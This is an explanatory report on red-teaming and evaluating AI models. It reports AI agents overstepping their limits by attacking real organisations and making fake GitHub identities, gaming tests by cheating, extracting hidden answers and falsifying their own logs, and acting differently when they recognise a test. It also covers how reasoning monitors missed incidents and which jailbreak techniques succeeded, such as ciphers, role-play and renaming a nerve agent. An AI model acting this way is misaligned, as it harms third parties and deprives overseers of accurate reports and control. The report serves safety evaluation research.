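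Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review, identified the incidents on the second and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the logs had contained the evidence for months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, which built the test environments, could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

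The search had also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The wider search makes another large omission less likely, but it still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

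Anthropic also changed its explanation. In the July report, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. In the new assessment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

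Anthropic then edited the log to strengthen the evidence that the system was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued the task about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet always stopped it from following its original plan. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, the first report went wrong by relying on what the models wrote.

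Anthropic had less success finding a cause in training. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, though the company doesn't know exactly what caused it.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, this test doesn't show what they would do to a real system.

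Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company has added tests based on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution, and expects other gaps remain in its testing.

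### Reading the Hugging Face logs with AI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done before and during the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A person reading at normal speed would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens.

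The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credit and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check this work, but short extracts made little sense out of context, and the reports often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

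The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one summary, an analysis agent didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent had perhaps been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no case in which the model lied during the analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

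OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show what share of the communicating agents joined the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

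Even a complete log can be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it did. The cases METR found were small and obvious, and it looked for subtler ones but found none. METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

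One cause was the test itself. Its designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the way the test required, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks would take away that pressure, but it wouldn't change how the models respond to impossible tasks elsewhere. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation like this to take weeks or months.

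## What a clean test result shows

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. A clean result, in which the model never fails, only sets an upper limit on its failure rate. More trials lower that limit. Whether it applies outside the test depends on who chose the inputs, which version of the model the testers used, and whether the model behaved normally. This is true for outside testers as well as developers.

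### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be without making a clean run too surprising. The usual convention is to find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

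Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

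Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators require it. When someone claims that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

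If a judge recognises only a fraction d of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n), where n is the number of independent trials. With a judge that misses half the failures, 1,000 trials with no detected failures give a bound of 0.6%. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of only 50 ideas, n may be closer to 50 and the bound, even with a perfect judge, closer to 6%. The 16,600 malicious emails that OpenAI's attacker sent to dots without success would give a bound of about 0.02% if they were independent, but they probably weren't, because one program wrote them all.

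### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that passed 1,000 trials could therefore still be easy to break for anyone who can automate repeated attempts.

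In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone keeps making the same harmful request. They sent 313 such requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. The table compares a single reply, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
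|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. But Olmo-3-7B failed on only 17.9%. So unless the judge makes more mistakes with some models than others, its errors can't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B.

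### Why real attackers do better

Both formulas assume that every attempt is a random draw from the same pool of inputs. Suppose instead that the average is 0.3% because three requests in every 1,000 always work and the rest never do. Repeating a refused request 500 times would then fail every time, but an attacker who worked out what the successful requests have in common would succeed every time. A tester who drew 1,000 requests at random would have a 5% chance of missing every request that works.

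Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing out harmful answers. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the riskiest rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it was 19%. A tester who sent the first version 1,000 times would almost certainly see no harmful answers, while someone using the second would need about five tries to get one.

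Attackers who learn from refusals don't have to find such wordings by luck. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply when each attempt builds on the last, as in the 2,638 attempts that OpenAI's attacker made on dots. If such a search finds nothing, the tester knows only that one method failed with one budget, and can't calculate a failure rate from that.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the failures found by automated red teaming don't show how likely failures are in any other set of prompts. This is because the method moves towards prompts that cause failures. A failure rate means something only for a stated distribution of inputs. Their estimates of how often replies were far too long or repetitive varied substantially when they changed the distribution.

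### Forecasting rare failures

A pass/fail test throws away information, because it doesn't distinguish a query that came close to causing a failure from one that never would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test:

1. For each query in the test set, estimate p, the probability that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
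2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so if the line holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries also multiplies it by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

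Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested forecasts from small samples on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of this kind, including some with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

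The method relies on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort the forecast. Jones and colleagues forecast for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. They assumed that queries after release would come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers wouldn't adapt. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling enough replies to catch every harmful answer would have taken too much computation.

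Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then count each reply less in proportion to how much more likely the alteration made it. A reply that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The method requires access to the model's weights.

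To test how a model behaves in ordinary use, developers can draw the test set from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details and the old model's last reply, and having the new model write another. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to study 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though its largest errors were around tenfold. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 50 times in ten million messages. Any attackers in the old conversations were adapting to the old model, so the replay doesn't show what they would try on the new one.

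### When the test differs from real use

A clean result may only mean that the attack was weak, as happened with many published defences that were later broken. Testers can check this by running the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new model is no evidence of security.

The released model may also differ from the tested one. When OpenAI examined successive GPT-5 models, it found one new kind of misbehaviour, most common in GPT-5.1, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Clean tests of an earlier model or checkpoint can't rule out behaviour that later training introduces, so a few trials on the final version may be more informative than thousands on an earlier one.

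New tools and permissions have a similar effect. An assistant that can read email but not send it will pass every test for leaking files by email. If the company later lets it send email, none of the earlier trials are relevant, and the rule of three gives no bound. OpenAI warns that past conversations may stop being representative after a new tool or a major product change. The test environment can also differ from its description, as it did when Anthropic's supposedly offline tests had internet access.

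### When the model exploits the scoring

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

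The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

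METR is independent of OpenAI in that it is a separate organisation, and it had good access, including to the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning. Independence and access didn't solve the problem, because the model's behaviour had made the measurement unreliable. The same could happen in a security test. If a model learns how the scorer recognises a failure, it can avoid whatever the scorer looks for and still do something harmful.

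METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner result could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better, and METR says distinguishing the two would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

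### When the model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among each company's models, the newest did best. These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or whether doing so changes what they do.

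The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they notice they are being tested. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in roughly similar cases from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They still behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

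The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's instruction. This test made the models look less safe than they were, but a test with a more obvious purpose could easily make models look safer than they are.

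Claude Fable 5.2 may be an example. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November 2026 forum post by peralice, reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the model's predecessor only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post also warns about clean-looking transcripts. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders of false alarms, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

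Anthropic checks both its models' internals and their written reasoning for signs that they recognise a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's tools linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how, or how much, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the other safety results up or down.

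Other findings suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness made harmful actions more likely in some cases. Much of the evidence covers only what models write down, and they may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking them afterwards doesn't show what they recognised while answering.

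Outside testers face the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any long-term goal.

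More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, but it recognised traditional tests nearly every time. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of test recognition next to each safety result.

### What a negative claim should state

The claim "We found no serious vulnerabilities" is hard to interpret or check. A defensible version would be more like this one, for an invented office assistant.

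| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who can email the user but has no account with the company |
| Access | Outputs only, with email and calendar tools on and all filters running |
| Effort | Two testers for ten days, plus 600 fixed attacks chosen independently from a stated collection |
| Version | The released checkpoint, with the permissions customers have |
| Judging rule | A program checks whether private data left the account, and caught 95 of 100 planted leaks |
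| Uncertainty | No leaks in the fixed attacks, so at most about 0.5% of attacks like these succeed, with 95% confidence |

The 0.5% comes from 3/(0.95 × 600) and applies only to the fixed attacks. The company can report what the two testers tried and for how long, but it shouldn't give a percentage for their results. It should also report how often the assistant appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and repeat the testing if it changes the model or adds new tools.

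## What outside testers have found that developers missed

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version, Astra broke one kind of limit more than four times as often as Sol. Outside testers have also broken safeguards that had held up well in a developer's own tests. Developers, in turn, have found failures that no outsider could have. Inside and outside tests tend to differ in several ways at once, so it is usually hard to say why one found a problem that the other missed.

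### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what a user sends to Claude and what Claude writes back. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the constitution) and has a language model generate many examples of each. The output filter scores a reply token by token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

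The filters are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Staff had already attacked the filters with automatically generated jailbreaks and used the results to train them. AISI and two testing companies, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, red-teamed other prototypes.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty Anthropic offered through HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

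The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

The bounty did expose two problems. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the reply. A test of the filter's accuracy would not have caught this error. The best reports also tended to exploit the grader. Some testers reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got very long replies that scored points because of their length.

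Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable help with every step of a weapons project. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a good argument about long projects if the steps are independent and the attacker has no other help. Willison's objection is stronger where one or two answers would be enough to do harm.

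The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. It then built a version that refused less and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the filters on. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the new version also resisted universal jailbreaks.

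In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Apparently the more permissive version |
| Testers | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
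| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry after grading | Automated grader throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". Anthropic's automated tests had already included ciphers and rewording, so the outsiders probably succeeded by adapting and combining known tricks.

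The two results differ less than they appear to. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The bounty result was therefore weak evidence that no such jailbreak existed, even for the stricter prototype.

Anthropic kept the filters unchanged during the challenge to give participants a fixed target, but said it would use the results to improve them. HackerOne's testers, UK AISI, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI later red-teamed versions of a successor to the filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

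### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. They published the results on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used an AI agent to hold about 1,250 long conversations with each model. They found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their standing instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make drugs or bombs, usually after just a direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

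OpenAI's results for Claude were also mixed. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the best of the models at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). In one jailbreak scenario, the gap with o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for its grader's mistakes. In one test of keeping a password secret, Opus 4 recognised the attack and decided to give nothing away, but then printed the password while explaining that the user's message didn't match it.

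Neither company claimed the comparison was fair. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. The set-up also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's instruction tests had the opposite bias, because they replayed attacks developed against OpenAI's own models. Claude may have resisted these attacks partly because they weren't designed for it.

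The exchange seems to have mostly confirmed what the developers already knew. OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models did better, and says the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. It valued Anthropic's less conventional tests, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, and Anthropic to progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. But GPT-5 came out in early August, so most of the work on it was probably under way before Anthropic had any results to share.

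### Government testers

AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their evaluation in November 2024. They published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 a month later. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across model generations.

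One of the clearest outside discoveries is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had tested the agent internally. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two conventional security flaws but at first thought them useless because other protections prevented their use. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that took control of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI cites quick repair of such flaws as a benefit of working with governments.

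In a pilot review in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, CNA reports.

### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

Real incidents, including one during UK AISI's own testing, led to its September 2026 test of Astra. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain software there. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and Sol took the other two.

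For the new test, AISI gave the agent a hard cybersecurity problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The environment was entirely simulated, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI used other language models to simulate the internet, then checked whether the agent carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on.

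The table compares this test with three that OpenAI ran itself. The figures are shares of test runs.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously attacked a planted service outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

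OpenAI had designed the first of these tests after the Hugging Face incident. It put a vulnerable service near some of its hardest cybersecurity problems and checked whether a model that was stuck would attack it. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero attack rate on two planted services gives only limited evidence about other tasks. AISI tested for attacks over the internet on other people's software. Both organisations had built their tests around failures they had recently seen, and Astra had improved on the kind OpenAI tested for but not on the kind AISI tested for.

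Sol may also have been less able to finish a supply-chain attack, so part of the increase may come from Astra's skill. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found Astra carried out several kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than Sol. The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems.

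Clearer instructions nearly eliminated the problem. OpenAI's results, published with the model on 3 September, show that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI published a higher figure than the 12%, 29.2%, later that month, so it may have changed the test or the way it counted attacks in between. According to OpenAI, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

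AISI's rates are for Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour. The test still suggests an easy precaution for customers who give an agent internet access, which is to state exactly which systems are in scope.

### Why outsiders succeeded

The best explanation for the Astra result is that AISI's testers started with different assumptions from OpenAI's. AISI had limited time and used a version of Petri, a tool that any developer could use. AISI's main advantage was a scenario that OpenAI's tests did not cover. That advantage is temporary, because OpenAI can run the same scenario on every later model.

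CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended more on specialist skill. Someone who knew only prompt injection might not have found the two flaws involved, and someone who knew only conventional security might have stopped there because the flaws seemed harmless. Governments can also bring in expertise for larger tests. AISI built a simulated company network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. However, the team had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

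More testers help when few people can find a particular flaw. Only 4 of the 339 participants in Anthropic's challenge answered all the questions. A team of ten people with the same mix of skills would have about an 89% chance of including no one who could do so. Anthropic's own staff are presumably better than the average participant, so this estimate overstates the disadvantage of a small team, but the scarcity of such people is a reason a developer might open a test to hundreds of strangers.

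The evidence that more time helps testers is less clear. Participants in the challenge first answered all eight questions on the sixth day, which suggests that persistence mattered. But Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day, and the whole challenge took fewer hours than the unsuccessful bounty.

None of these cases shows how much it helps that outside testers don't share the developer's incentives. Bounty hunters earn money by breaking a system, while its developer's staff may want to release it. But paying for high scores also encouraged the bounty hunters to exploit the grader. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company had a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, yet both praised some of the other's models above their own. They also showed each other their results before publication, which may have made them more careful or more polite. The terms of outsiders'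 access and pay could matter as much as whether they work for the developer.

### What only developers could find

Some failures are too rare for a small outside test to catch. OpenAI used Astra and Sol to replay 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user had asked why they were getting duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

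Astra's rate was about 0.06%, so an outsider who ran 500 equally realistic tasks would have a 73% chance of seeing no such behaviour. Few outsiders could have assembled such tasks, because they came from a company's private work. The same data showed that most other kinds of unwanted behaviour were less common in Astra than in Sol, but that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often, which a developer who looked only at the overall improvement would have missed.

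Developers can also watch a problem grow during training. OpenAI measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned how someone would grade or monitor it, and found a slight increase over training that varied with the data. An outsider who receives only the finished checkpoint can measure the final rate but can't tell when it rose. Apollo Research also couldn't see Sol's reasoning when it tested Astra, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested.

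Logs are especially useful for finding what has already gone wrong. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models, and the affected organisations it reached had not noticed them. It also found from its records of the public challenge that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Participants could see only that a submission had failed, and most of those affected tried again.

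Access to internal information can help with attacks as well, as it did in OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of Astra.

Understanding an incident sometimes requires information from both outsiders and the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems, but OpenAI had the records needed to explain how its agents had escaped.

### Which discoveries become public

Outsiders probably find a smaller share of flaws, relative to developers, than published cases suggest. An outside team gains attention by publishing a serious flaw, and the developer can show that it welcomes scrutiny. When an employee finds the same flaw in an unfinished model, the company may fix it without publishing anything.

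Published findings can overstate the share of flaws that outsiders discover, because developers may publish fewer of their own. Suppose employees find 100 flaws and publish 5, while outsiders find 10 and publish 8. Outsiders would account for 62% of the published flaws but only 9% of all those found. The order of testing adds to this bias. Outsiders usually start after the developer has removed the easy flaws, so what they find is what the developer missed or left unfixed. Nobody checks how many of the developer's earlier discoveries the outsiders would have missed.

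Outside testers do publish some negative results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of any of the four models they tested sabotaging safety research. Other outside findings may stay private because of agreements with the developer, which would make the published record undercount what outsiders discover. The number of published discoveries is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders or developers are better at testing.

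### What a controlled comparison would need

In a fair comparison, an inside team and an outside team would receive the same frozen version of a system at the same time, with equal hours, computing power and access. Neither would see the other's results. Judges who didn't know which team had submitted a finding would rate its severity under rules fixed in advance. Both teams would publish all their results, including unsuccessful attacks.

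This comparison would still not show why one team did better. The organisers could measure how much logs and weights help by giving them to only one of two similar outside teams. They could measure the effect of incentives by paying some employees a bonus for each serious flaw they find and guaranteeing that a delayed release would not hurt their careers. Repeating the experiment on several systems would help separate the effect of independence from the talent of particular people.

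The closest published example is a review of a document rather than an attack on a system. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against human interests. They also released two reviews of the report, one internal and one by METR, which readers can compare because both reviewers considered the same claims.

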